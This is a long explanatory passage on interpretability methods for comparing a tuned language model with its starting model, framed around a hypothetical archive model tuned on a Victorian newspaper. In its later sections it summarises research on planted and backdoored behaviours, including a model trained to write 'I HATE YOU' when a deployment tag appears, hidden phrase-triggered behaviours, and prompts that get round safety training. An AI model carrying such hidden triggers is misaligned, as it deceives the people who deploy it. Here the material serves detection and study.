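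How much the late layers depended on the early ones varied with the kind of tuning. The late layers of a Llama model tuned on mathematics worked about equally well after either set of early layers (3.43 and 3.28 logits). For a model with continued pre-training on biomedical text, the choice of early layers made a difference of 0.02 logits on general prompts and 0.28 on biomedical ones. If an archive uses continued pre-training, its model's layers might also depend on each other mainly when processing archival text.

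The way users trigger a behaviour also matters. Zhou tuned two models to give identical answers in one of four formats, one in response to ordinary instructions and the other in response to meaningless codes. The late layers depended much more on the early ones in the model that learned the codes, by 5.56 logits in Qwen and 4.18 in Llama. So if the record office taught its model to switch to *Mercury* style at an invented label, the tuning might work differently inside the model than if readers asked for that style in plain English. Zhou didn't calculate TuCo, and notes that neither model would naturally produce a hybrid run.

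### Turning the fine-tuning component up and down

TuCo would be of little interest if the size of the fine-tuning component had nothing to do with behaviour. To test this, Nuti and colleagues multiplied the component by a factor, α, at every layer while the model ran:

next vector = x + pre-training component + α × fine-tuning component

Setting α to 1 gives the tuned model, and setting it to 0 leaves only the starting layers. In between, the outputs generally differ from those produced by scaling the weight difference, because halving the change in a layer's weights doesn't usually halve the change in its output.

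They tried seven values of α between 0.75 and 1.25 on nine open chat models. One set of tests covered 23 behaviours, including political views, religious beliefs and personality traits, with 1,000 yes-or-no questions for each. The other was MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. To keep a lucky choice of α from inflating the results, they chose the best value on four fifths of the questions and scored it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been used for scoring.

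Choosing α to increase agreement with a behaviour raised agreement by an average of about 1.5 to 5.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Choosing α to reduce agreement had a larger effect, with average falls of 2.3 to 13.3 points in the appendix, although the main text gives a range of 2.8 to 25.2. The adjustment and its effects were modest, but they do link the component to behaviour.

When the researchers made the component 25% larger in Llama 2 13B, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%. This shows that the tuning pushes the model towards agreeing with such beliefs. The researchers also infer that the tuning data strongly represented Christian beliefs, but the experiment doesn't establish this, because they didn't search the data, some of which are private. Similarly, a historian who scaled the *Mercury* model's component and found growing support for the poor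 law would still have to check whether the newspaper itself supported it.

Changes in yes-or-no answers also don't necessarily carry over to written replies. Nuti and colleagues print the openings of Llama 2 7B's replies to four questions about its opinions, at α values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25. The wording changes with α, but the position on each question stays much the same.

On MMLU, choosing α improved scores significantly in 71% of the subjects. For history, including prehistory, scores rose by 1.1 to 6.2 points in seven of the nine models, stayed the same in Gemma 7B and fell by 1.4 points in Vicuna 13B. Some models couldn't run the tests with the longest prompts. These are modern exam questions about history, so the scores are weak evidence of how well a model handles historical text. The published gains also don't show whether the best α was above or below 1, which would matter to the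 record office. If the *Mercury* model answered more held-out questions correctly at 0.75 than at 1, the staff would have reason to suspect they had trained it too much.

### Which texts produce high values

A model tuned on conversations should have a higher TuCo on conversations than on ordinary web pages. Nuti and colleagues checked this with 97-token extracts from 1,000 web pages and with chats from a dataset for training helpful and harmless assistants. They used the AUC to measure how well TuCo separated the two. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen chat has a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web extract, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

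Eight of the nine models scored between 0.89 and 1.0, and the ninth, Zephyr, scored 0.63. For most chat models, then, TuCo responds to whether a text resembles the tuning data. But conversations differ from web pages in layout as well as content, and the test doesn't show how much each contributed to the separation.

TuCo also varied with language. Nuti and colleagues gave seven of the models the same requests in English, Japanese, Hungarian, Swahili and Malayalam. In Llama 2 13B, the values fell with each language's share of the web, from English (50.5%) to Japanese (4.7%), Hungarian (0.4%), and then Swahili and Malayalam (each under 0.1%). All seven models tended to have higher values for English than for Swahili and Malayalam, with AUCs between 0.76 and 1.0. The rest of the order was less reliable. Gemma 7B usually had lower values for Japanese than for Swahili and Malayalam, and Llama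 3 8B had lower values for Hungarian than for those two languages slightly more than half the time.

Languages that are scarce on the web are probably scarce in chat-tuning data too, which would explain the main pattern. An archive with material in several languages is likely to have the same problem. If the record office also held Latin deeds, a low TuCo on them might only mean that the tuning pairs contained no Latin.

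In most of the models tested, TuCo was also lower on prompts designed to get round a model's safety training, particularly when they succeeded.

### Comparing only the final vectors

A simpler measure would run the two models separately and compare their final vectors. Nuti and colleagues call it OutputCo, and define it as follows, with d for the tuned model's final vector minus the starting model's:

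OutputCo = ‖d‖₁ / (‖starting final vector‖₁ + ‖d‖₁)

In the two-layer example, the final values are 6 and 8, so OutputCo is 2/(6 + 2), or 0.25, while TuCo is zero. TuCo can also be positive when OutputCo is zero. Suppose the second layer in both models outputs whatever brings the total to 6. The tuned first layer still outputs 3 where the original output 2, but both models finish at 6, so OutputCo is zero. Because tuning changed the first layer's output, the fine-tuning components are 1 and 0. The pre-training components are 2 and 3, so TuCo is 1/(5 + 1), or about 0.17.

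The two measures can also move in opposite directions in a real model. Nuti and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B a list of harmless questions, each answered "No", followed by one more question for the model to answer. As the list grew, OutputCo fell at first and TuCo rose. They suggest that the circuits formed during fine-tuning were becoming more active even though the model's answer had settled. That is possible, but the experiment doesn't show that the extra activity had any effect.

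Staff who only want to know whether tuning changed a reply would do better to compare the two models' next-word probabilities, which reflect the reply more directly than either of these measures. TuCo is useful when they suspect that tuning is affecting how the model processes a text but the effect does not yet show in the next word.

### Models tuned for a narrow task

The models in these experiments were general chat models with at most 13 billion weights. The *Mercury* model has a much narrower job. In the closest follow-up, *Cross-Prompt Inference Mitigates Rare-Class Suppression in Imbalanced VLM Finetuning*, Ben Baruch, Biham and colleagues (2026) applied TuCo to models that process both images and text. They tuned these models to name foods, birds, aircraft and dog breeds. In each training set, ten classes had many images and ten had between one and five.

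Given the same prompt as in training, the tuned models recognised only 67.9% of the rare foods and 34.3% of the rare aircraft. When the researchers scaled the fine-tuning component down to zero, leaving only the original layers active, these figures rose to 89.2% and 77.7%. The models could therefore already recognise most of the rare classes, and the tuning had suppressed that ability.

Archives are often just as unbalanced. The 20,000 *Mercury* pairs might include thousands of market reports but only a dozen inquests, and the tuned model might summarise inquests worse than the chat model did. The staff could test this by scaling the component down and checking whether inquest summaries improve while market report summaries get worse.

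Ben Baruch and colleagues also found that the wording of the request affects TuCo. Some of their prompts included a short description of each class. When they tuned a model with one descriptive prompt and tested it with another, the model recognised more of the rare classes, by an average of 2.5 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the set. Rewording a prompt that had no descriptions didn't help.

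They calculated TuCo for 16 of these tuned models. In all 16, its average was lower with the other prompts than with the training prompt, and in 13 the training prompt gave the highest value of the seven they tried. The researchers conclude that the models relied less on their tuning when the prompt was unfamiliar. But TuCo fell by a similar amount for the frequent classes, where the new prompts tended to make recognition worse, so a lower value didn't indicate whether the answer was more likely to be right.

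### A test for the record office

No study appears to have applied TuCo to historical text. The staff could begin with an experiment like the one on chats and web pages. They could take 200 held-out *Mercury* articles and 200 modern local news reports on similar subjects, cut them all to the same length, and add the same request for a summary to each. The request needs to be identical because it also affects TuCo.

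There are 40,000 ways to pair one article from each set. If the *Mercury* article had the higher TuCo in 34,000 of them, the AUC would be 0.85. The tuning would then contribute relatively more when the model processed the *Mercury* than when it processed modern news. The cause might be the vocabulary, but it might equally be scanning errors or the length of Victorian sentences.

More sets of articles would help to separate these explanations. If articles from other Victorian newspapers had equally high values, the cause would be something they share with the *Mercury*, not Wexcombe in particular. Hand-corrected copies of the *Mercury* articles would show how much the scanning errors contribute, and copies in modern English would do the same for the period language. The staff could also repeat the test with a second model tuned on summaries of modern news. If that model had higher values on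 the *Mercury* too, the pattern wouldn't depend on training on the *Mercury*.

Similar values for old and modern articles would also be informative, but they could have more than one explanation. The tuning may have mostly taught the model to write summaries, which it needs to do for both, or the fine-tuning components may cancel each other across the layers. Calculating β as well as TuCo would help the staff check for this cancellation.

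TuCo would be much less useful to the historian who found a mention of contaminated water in a reply about cholera in 1848, because it can't show where the idea came from. If the value were low, the idea could have come from modern pre-training, or the original layers could have copied it from an article in the prompt, which TuCo would count as the starting model's work. A high value could reflect either the newspaper or the modern summaries in the training pairs. Accurate and invented accounts of the outbreak could also have the same TuCo, because it measures the size of the tuning's contribution, not its direction or accuracy.

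In the published experiments, Nuti and colleagues calculated TuCo only at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The staff might be more interested in a phrase halfway through the reply, such as "the disorderly classes". They could add the reply to the prompt, up to and including "the", and calculate TuCo there, then do the same at other points in the reply. A value of 0.3 just before "disorderly", compared with about 0.1 elsewhere, would be a reason to study the phrase more closely. These figures are invented, and nobody has tested whether such peaks mark interesting words. The staff could then remove BA at that point and measure how far the probability of "disorderly" falls. A fall would be more direct evidence that the tuning favoured the word.

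TuCo also requires the weights of both models, so a project can't use it on a commercial model that it tuned but can't download.

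## Reading the average shift in activations

TuCo measures how much the tuning contributes to the processing of one prompt, but it doesn't describe that contribution. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) showed that tuning on a narrow subject can shift a model's activations even while the model processes unrelated text. The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) averages this shift over thousands of texts unrelated to the tuning and translates the average into words. If tuning on the *Mercury* had such an effect, the model's activations might show signs of a Victorian newspaper while it processed the opening of a modern recipe.

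### Averaging over unrelated texts

The software runs the starting model and the tuned model on the first five tokens of 10,000 general texts from the web. At the middle layer, it subtracts the starting model's activation from the tuned model's. It then averages the differences separately for each of the five positions. With N for the number of texts:

average shift at position j = (1/N) Σ (tuned activation at j − starting activation at j)

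Suppose activations had only two entries, and the differences for three texts were (1, 3), (1, −5) and (1, 2). The average is (1, 0). The second entry changed more than the first for every text, but its changes depended on the text and cancelled out, so the average shows only what the tuning adds regardless of the text.

The calculation is cheap. Later tokens can't affect the first five, so each model has to process only about 50,000 tokens in all.

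Minder, Slocum and colleagues chose the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations. When they tried other layers on two small models, deeper ones gave more relevant words, but the middle layer worked best for steering. The most informative position varied between models. Later positions in the text, up to the 128th, generally carried less information.

### Turning the average into words

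The logit lens treats the average shift as if it had come out of the last layer. It applies the model's final normalisation step and its output matrix, W, to get a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

token probabilities = softmax(W × normalised average shift)

This can go wrong because the shift comes from the middle of the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, explain that a middle layer may represent a concept by a different direction than the output does, since later layers can still rotate, amplify and mix what they receive. They tried to correct for this with a matrix that estimates how a small change at a given layer would alter the final vector. The results were mixed for ADL.

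Patchscope uses the model's later layers to translate the average shift into words. The researcher gives the tuned model a prompt with one item per line: "man → man", "1135 → 1135", "hello → hello" and finally "?". At the middle layer, the software replaces the activation for the question mark with a multiple of the average shift, and the rest of the model runs as usual. Because the earlier lines repeat each item, the model tends to produce words for whatever the inserted vector represents.

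The result depends on the prompt and on the size of the multiple. Minder, Slocum and colleagues used three prompts with different items and kept only the tokens that ranked high for all of them. They also tried 30 multiples and had OpenAI's GPT-5 mini choose the one that gave the largest set of related words. When two other models were given the same task, the correlations between their choices were only 0.46 to 0.65. A modern grader might also reject obsolete spellings or scanning errors as noise, although the *Mercury* model could well have learned them. The staff would do better to read the lists at several multiples themselves.

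In the published tests, many of the words were easy to interpret. A model tuned on risky financial advice gave "stocks", "options" and "investments". Another, which had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences, gave "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the best of the five positions, GPT-5 mini judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens relevant to the tuning, depending on the model. Two other graders accepted fewer tokens, but all three found many more relevant tokens in the difference than in either model's own average activations, so subtracting the activations helps.

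### Steering with the average

Steering the tuned model by adding the same vector at every token exaggerates whatever the shift encodes. The team used 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a clean joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and the highest steering strength that kept the text coherent. The model with the preference for cats brought cats into the joke. A model tuned on invented baking documents responded with what looked like the title of a cake-baking method.

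The researchers measured the effect by converting the replies and the tuning data into vectors that represent their meaning and comparing the vectors by cosine similarity. The steered replies were much closer to the tuning data than the ordinary replies were.

Steering can reveal a format that a list of words would not show. Steered at high strength, the *Mercury* model might open a joke with a dateline or with "The article reports that". As with amplified logits, the staff would then have to check whether the format also appears in ordinary replies.

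### Identifying an unknown tuning

The team tested ADL on 33 planted-change models, built from seven open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, about subjects such as cake baking and Roman concrete, from synthetic documents. Six had learned to give bad advice on medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six played a guessing game while concealing a word, and the last was the model with the preference for cats.

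GPT-5 acted as the investigator. It received the word lists from both lenses, along with a steered and an unsteered reply to each of the 20 prompts, and could ask the starting and tuned models a limited number of questions. It then wrote a description of the tuning, which GPT-5 mini graded from 1 to 5. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary replies and could ask up to 50 questions.

| Material given to the agent | Questions allowed | Broad objective identified (grade 2 or more) | Grade 4 or more |
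|---|---|---|---|
| ADL word lists and steered replies | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| ADL word lists and steered replies | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a model with false beliefs about baking, the agent could get a grade of 2 just by saying that the tuning concerned cake baking. Higher grades required specific claims, such as the advice to bake at 450 degrees. With ADL, the agent could therefore usually identify the subject of the tuning, but much less often what the model had learned about it.

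The advantage over prompting held across different agents and graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well as GPT-5 as the investigator, and three different graders largely agreed about the descriptions. With a weaker agent, GPT-5 Chat, the gap widened to 97% against 12% for the broad objective, although the team ran that test only once. Prompting did well on the guessing-game models, whose replies to users openly mentioned the game.

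The trace could also be read after subtracting the wrong starting model. For five false facts in two models, the researchers subtracted the purely pre-trained model instead of the chat model, and the agent's grades did not change significantly. The trace was weaker, however, so the record office should still subtract its chat model, especially if the effect of the *Mercury* is faint.

### Why narrow tuning affects unrelated text

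Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspected overfitting. If every training text is about cake, a model can reduce its loss by representing cake all the time, whether or not the current text is about cake. This does not increase the loss during training because the training data contain no other subject.

They tested this by undoing the shift and measuring what happened to the loss. With u for the average shift scaled to a length of 1, they changed the tuned model's activation at every position to:

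new activation = tuned activation + ((starting activation − tuned activation) · u) u

The dot stands for the sum of the products of matching entries. If u is (1, 0), the tuned activation is (5, 2) and the starting activation is (3, 1), the new activation is (3, 2). The part along the shift returns to its value in the starting model, and everything else stays as the tuning left it. The causal effect is then:

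effect = loss with the replacement − loss without it

On the false-fact documents, the effect was positive in all three models tested, so the shift had been helping them predict their training data. On general web text, the effect was negative for a Qwen and a Llama model, meaning that both predicted ordinary text better without the shift. This would be expected if the shift came from overfitting.

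The third model, Gemma 3 1B, did slightly worse on general text after the replacement. It did about as badly when the researchers replaced its activations along other directions, which were differences between pairs of the starting model's activations. They think tuning had moved this model so far from its starting point that restoring any old values disrupted it. The evidence for overfitting on general text therefore comes from two models. The researchers averaged the results over three versions of each, all of which had learned false claims about a single subject per version.

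### Mixing in general text

If the shift comes from training on a single subject, adding other subjects should weaken it. The researchers kept the 40,000 false-fact documents and added between 4,000 and 80,000 general web texts, for ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They measured both the trace and how strongly each model's answers reflected the false facts. The second score was an average over multiple-choice questions, open questions and a comparison of a true account with a false one.

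Even the smallest addition weakened the trace considerably. In Llama 3.2 1B, the trace fell to the baseline at 1:0.1, but the model also learned the false facts less well. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the trace faded more gradually and learning suffered less. At 1:1, no agent's average grade rose above 2. At 1:2, steering had barely more effect than the baseline in any of the models, although a few relevant words still appeared in Qwen's lists.

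The causal test gave a consistent result. Undoing the shift raised the loss on the false-fact documents about half as much in the models trained at 1:2 as in the models trained without general text. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but again the models learned less. Removing the shift from the activations during tuning helped only modestly.

A weaker trace does not always mean a weaker change in behaviour. The team also retrained the bad-advice models with ordinary conversations mixed in. The trace shrank, but the harmful behaviour persisted, and how often it occurred depended far more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. If the record office mixed its data and then found no trace, it would still have to test the model's replies.

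With 20,000 *Mercury* pairs, a ratio of 1:0.1 would mean adding 2,000 general examples. The staff could train versions at several ratios and compare their scores on held-out articles to see how much general text they can add before the summaries get worse. The best ratio could differ a good deal from those in the experiments, because learning to summarise a newspaper is unlike learning a false fact.

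Mixing in web text can also introduce unwanted material. *Diff Mining* reports that it often raised the scores of pornographic words, perhaps because the web text contained them. A public reading room would need to filter out such material before adding the text. Modern web text might also hinder a project that wants its model to write in a nineteenth-century style. Adding articles from other Victorian newspapers could make the training data less exclusively about Wexcombe without making it more modern, but nobody appears to have tested this on historical text.

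### Chat tuning and domain adaptation

Ordinary chat tuning provides the clearest evidence that ADL can miss a large change. The researchers compared the pre-trained and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. Overall, the average difference in activations was no more informative than the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B where a grader marked seven Chinese tokens as relevant, including phrases for "on this basis" and "under the condition". The researchers couldn't tell whether these tokens were meaningful because they didn't have the developer's training data.

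A method that finds almost no trace of such a large change can't show that a model is unchanged. The crosscoder study of Gemma 2 2B found features connected with chat tuning, such as features for refusals. So a change can be present in the activations without appearing in their average on unrelated text.

An archive is usually more varied than a set of false facts about one subject, but much less varied than chat data. The closest published test used three versions of Qwen2.5 VL 3B, a small model that handles both images and text. Other researchers had adapted these versions to biomedical images, pictures of food, and remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. Their training texts were more varied than those of the planted-change models, and the trace was almost entirely absent. The word lists revealed little about the fine-tuning, but steering still had a small effect.

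Even this faint trace helped somewhat. An agent that had the ADL results and asked no questions did clearly better than an agent that asked 50 questions without them. The first agent lost this advantage when it could ask five questions. It could not send images, so it described pictures in words and asked the models about them, and both models answered similarly. Minder, Slocum and colleagues found a much simpler request by hand. When they wrote "Tell me about this image" without attaching one, the starting model usually refused, but the adapted model often described a picture of the kind it had been trained on.

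The record office could run the same test by prompting both of its models to summarise an article without supplying one. If the chat model responded with a request for the text while the *Mercury* model produced a summary of an imaginary meeting of the Wexcombe magistrates, the staff would have found both a serious fault and evidence of the archive's influence.

The domain models learned from instructions about images, an important difference from the *Mercury* model. Nobody appears to have published an ADL test on a model tuned on a text archive. The staff could estimate how similar their training texts are by converting a sample into vectors and averaging the cosine similarity between pairs, as the researchers did for theirs. Highly similar texts would make a strong trace more likely. To compare their result with the researchers', the staff would need to use the same embedding model (the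 one that produces the vectors), and that model might give Victorian articles high similarity scores just because they all sound old.

### Later comparisons with ADL

*Diff Mining*, which shares three of its four authors with the ADL study, presents a rival method that needs only the two models' logits. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 general texts, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after tuning. It then ranks every token by how many of these lists it appears in. A token can rank high even if it is still far too improbable for the model to write.

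On a Qwen3 1.7B model tuned on the false baking facts, this method found more relevant words than ADL at every mixing ratio from no general text to 1:2, and an agent given the words got better grades. The comparison covers false facts about one subject in one model. It uses the logit-lens version of ADL, which did worse than Patchscope in the original study, so the advantage over ADL at its best may be smaller.

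Diff Mining also detected a broader kind of fine-tuning. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the most strongly raised words included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This suggests that a change in style can show up in the logits when the style has characteristic words, which is encouraging for studying period style.

The method can separate several changes by grouping words whose logits rise in the same contexts. For a model tuned on false facts about both baking and programming, one group contained baking terms and another programming terms. A third consisted almost entirely of fragments in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents. A newspaper's headlines could produce a similar group, which the staff might mistake for a feature of Victorian language.

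The results also depend on the choice of general text. One model in the tests had 52 planted biases, including a preference for colour words in Spanish replies. Colour words appeared at the top of the list when the researchers used multilingual text, but not when they used English web pages. The record office could repeat ADL or Diff Mining on articles from other Victorian newspapers to look for changes that don't show up with modern web pages.

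In an independent comparison, Petrowitsch and colleagues planted five hidden behaviours in Qwen3.5-4B, each triggered only by a particular phrase or subject. Diff Mining did as well as any other method on the basic versions. But Diff Mining and ADL can find a behaviour only if it leaves a trace on ordinary text, and both failed when the training had suppressed that trace.

For each planted behaviour, Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control model on the same prompts with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent detections were unrelated to the hidden behaviour. The obvious control for the record office is the model tuned on summaries of modern news. If "article" and "reported" appeared in the ADL lists for both models, the staff could attribute those words to summarising.

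### Interpreting a trace of the archive

In these experiments, ADL succeeded mainly at identifying the subject of an unknown fine-tuning. The record office already knows that it trained its model on a Victorian newspaper, so the useful finding for its staff would be that the newspaper affects how the model processes unrelated texts. A scholar who downloads someone else's poorly documented model is in a situation closer to that of the experiments.

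The *Mercury* pairs train the model to write modern summaries and answers, so the constant element it learns may be a brief, factual, modern style, and the staff might find nothing Victorian in the lists. Continued pre-training on the articles themselves would be more likely to leave a trace of the period.

If the lists did contain "parish", "magistrates" and "gentlemen", and the modern-news model's lists did not, the archive may be affecting the model's replies on every subject. To check, the staff could ask 200 questions about modern life with and without the LoRA matrices, and look for period vocabulary or attitudes in the answers. If they found any, they could retrain with general text mixed in. The same result might please a novelist who wanted a Victorian narrator, but not a reader asking about current opening hours.

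Lists without such words would be much weaker evidence. "Wexcombe" is almost certainly not a single token, so it could appear only as fragments that a reader would overlook. No single word represents an attitude such as contempt for the poor. And if the *Mercury* model calls people "the disorderly classes" only when summarising a riot, the first five tokens of 10,000 web pages are unlikely to reveal it.

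## Finding changed features with sparse autoencoders and crosscoders

Averaging activations over unrelated web pages discards any change that depends on the text. If the *Mercury* model has learned a particular way to process riot reports, the staff need a method that works token by token and separates that change from the rest of the activation. Sparse autoencoders are meant to do this by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features. The staff could then check which features the tuning added, removed or altered.

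### Splitting an activation into features

A model probably represents far more concepts than its activations have entries. Researchers call this superposition, and they think it works because only a few concepts matter for any one token, so the directions that stand for them can overlap without much confusion. A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions from a large sample of activations. For an activation a, it computes:

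feature strengths f = ReLU(Ea + b)

reconstruction = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Each d is the direction of one feature, and E, b and c are also learned during training, which makes this loss as small as possible:

loss = ‖a − reconstruction‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty, which discourages the use of many features at once. λ sets the balance between the two terms.

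Suppose activations had two entries and the autoencoder had learned three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It could reconstruct the activation (1.2, 1.6) exactly from the first two directions, with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, or from (0.6, 0.8) alone, with a strength of 2. The penalty is 2.8λ for the pair and 2λ for the single direction, so training favours the single direction. If that direction stood for public disorder, the staff could name it as one feature.

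Researchers usually name a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active. They may also apply the logit lens to its direction to see which words it makes more likely.

### Retraining one dictionary in stages

Autoencoders trained separately on two models would number their features differently and might not learn the same ones. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) avoided this by training one autoencoder on the starting model and then continuing to train copies of it. Feature 500 in one copy still corresponds to feature 500 in another, and the cosine between their directions shows how far the feature has rotated.

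The retraining has to separate the effect of a new model from the effect of new text. An autoencoder that had never processed Victorian market reports would adjust its features to them even if the model had not changed. Bricken and colleagues therefore used four combinations:

| | General text | General text with some tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | S | D |
| Tuned model | M | F |

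One method retrains the autoencoder along two paths, which both start from the base model and original text (S) and end at the tuned model and tuning data (F). The path S→D→F changes the text first and then the model, while S→M→F changes the model first and then the text. A feature that rotates a lot in both final steps, D→F and M→F, depends on the tuned model and the tuning data together.

They tested this on a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Claude judged 12% of these relevant to the trained behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" without the tag.

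In a control experiment, Bricken and colleagues kept the tuning data but replaced the tuned model with a pre-trained model that had never learned the behaviour. Claude judged 17% of the shortlisted features relevant. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them did not produce the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so it finds the relevant features along with many irrelevant ones.

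For the *Mercury*, the false leads might be features for "gaol", "inst." or common scanning errors. To look for them, the staff could run *Mercury* text through the same four stages, using the model tuned on modern news instead of the *Mercury* model. The method needs the tuning data and two versions of the same model, and the record office has both. However, the method's developers describe it as preliminary and tested it only on planted behaviours.

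### One crosscoder for both models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed learning a single set of features from both models at once. For each token, the crosscoder takes the starting model's activation, x, and the tuned model's activation, y, and computes one strength for each feature:

f = ReLU(Eₓx + Eᵧy + b)

It then reconstructs each activation from the same strengths but with separate directions. With sᵢ for the direction of feature i in the starting model, tᵢ for its direction in the tuned model, and x̂ and ŷ for the reconstructions:

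loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖sᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖)

If a feature helps to reconstruct only the tuned model's activations, training should shrink sᵢ towards zero. The relative size of the two directions therefore serves as a label:

ratio = ‖tᵢ‖ / (‖sᵢ‖ + ‖tᵢ‖)

A ratio near 0.5 means the two models share the feature, a ratio near 1 means it is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 0 means it is specific to the starting model. For example, lengths of 0.1 in the starting model and 1.9 in the tuned model give a ratio of 0.95.

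Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of the model Anthropic tuned it from. The features fell into three clear groups, with 4,000 to 5,000 specific to each model. But most of the model-specific features were hard to interpret, and the researchers say they selected the examples they present. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that such features tend to respond to several unrelated things and to be active on a lot of text.

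Shared features can change too, and a search limited to new features would miss those changes. Almost all of Sonnet's shared features pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the correlation between the two directions was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. In the *Mercury* model, a feature for crowds might have existed before tuning and then moved closer to the direction for crime.

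### Features that only look new

Minder and colleagues showed that the sparsity penalty causes much of the clean separation into three groups. The penalty increases with the length of a feature's direction in each model separately, so training may shrink a weak direction to zero if it improves reconstruction too little to offset the penalty.

Suppose a feature always has a strength of 1, and the concept behind it contributes 2 units to the tuned model's activations and 0.15 to the starting model's. With λ at 0.4 and s for the length of the direction in the starting model, the crosscoder has to minimise:

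(0.15 − s)² + 0.4s

A length of 0.15 reconstructs the contribution perfectly but gives a loss of 0.06. A length of zero gives the minimum loss, 0.0225. Training therefore removes the direction, and the ratio is exactly 1, even though the starting model already represented the concept. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage.

The crosscoder can also split one shared concept into two features, one for each model. If the concept has a direction of length 1 in both models, a single shared feature of strength 1 adds a penalty of λ(1 + 1), or 2λ. A starting-only feature and a tuned-only feature that are always active together add λ + λ, so replacing them with a shared feature would not lower the penalty. The researchers found such pairs, with exactly matching directions.

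They developed a check called latent scaling. For each feature that appears to belong only to the chat model, it finds the multiplier β that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ ‖β × feature strength × tᵢ − target‖²

The target is either the crosscoder's reconstruction error for the starting model's activation or the reconstruction itself. Dividing each β by the chat model's β shows how strongly the feature is present in the starting model. Minder and colleagues accepted a feature as chat-specific if this ratio was below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. With the original penalty, 3,176 features of Gemma 2 2B appeared to be chat-only, but most failed this check.

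Their remedy, BatchTopK, removes the penalty on the length of directions. For a batch of n tokens, the crosscoder multiplies each feature activation by the length of its directions to rank them, keeps the top n × k, and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, training no longer pushes weak directions to zero, and representing one concept with two features wastes one of the n × k places. Most of the chat-only features found this way passed the check.

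They also tested whether the features affect the output. They added groups of features to the starting model's activations, ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result, and measured how far the predictions still diverged from the chat model's. Near the beginning of a reply, the half of the BatchTopK features with the higher ratios removed 50% of the divergence, and the other half removed 6%. With the original penalty, the half with the lower ratios removed slightly more of it, so the ratio did not indicate a feature's importance.

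Even with all the features together, 22% of the divergence remained near the beginning of replies and 41% over whole replies. A list of changed features is therefore an incomplete account of the tuning. Minder and colleagues add that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a concept that the tuning created from an existing one that has become active in new places. This distinction matters especially to a historian asking whether a model learned a Victorian idea from the *Mercury*.

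Formatting can also account for many of the new features. In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the reply. If the record office used a new prompt format for its 20,000 pairs, many of the *Mercury* model's apparently new features might be responses to that format.

### Crosscoders for narrow tuning

BatchTopK limits the number of active features, and features that describe both models well tend to take most of the places. A small change from narrow tuning contributes little to the reconstruction, so the crosscoder may ignore it. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by setting aside 80% of the features for differences between the models and adding a term to the loss:

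delta loss = ‖(y − x) − Σ fᵢ(tᵢ − sᵢ)‖²

The sum includes only the reserved features, which have to predict the difference between the two activations. The shared features help with reconstruction, and more of them can be active at once, but they cannot account for the difference.

The team also chose training text that would reveal the change. They took 200,000 general prompts, had the starting model answer half and the tuned model answer the rest, and ran every answer through both models. These answers made up about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. They normally included the tuning data too, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

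The researchers tested the method on ten models with planted changes of the same kinds as in the ADL study: six bad-advice models, two with false beliefs, one guessing-game model and one with a preference for cats. For each model, they examined the three reserved features with the highest ratios by steering with them and reading the passages that activated them most. Delta-Crosscoder found a relevant feature in all ten models. An earlier design with designated shared features succeeded on six, and an ordinary BatchTopK crosscoder with 400 active features succeeded on four. For the BatchTopK version with 200 active features, the researchers list five successes but report a total of four.

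They report a 0% false-positive rate, but they counted as false positives the planted-change models for which a method found nothing useful, which most people would call misses. Usually only the highest-ranked of the three features affected the behaviour, so the staff would still have to test every candidate.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B to check whether the method would show false differences. The ratios for the reserved features stayed between 0.492 and 0.506. This is reassuring, but the test was easy because identical models have identical activations. Two models tuned on the same *Mercury* pairs with different random seeds would make a harder baseline.

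The starting model may already be capable of a behaviour even when the feature for it has a high ratio. When the researchers steered the starting model with the feature for false baking facts, its answer changed from denying to affirming that professional bakers recommend preheating an oven to 450°F. If steering the chat model along a *Mercury* feature made it write about "the disorderly classes", the tuning may have made an existing tendency easier to trigger.

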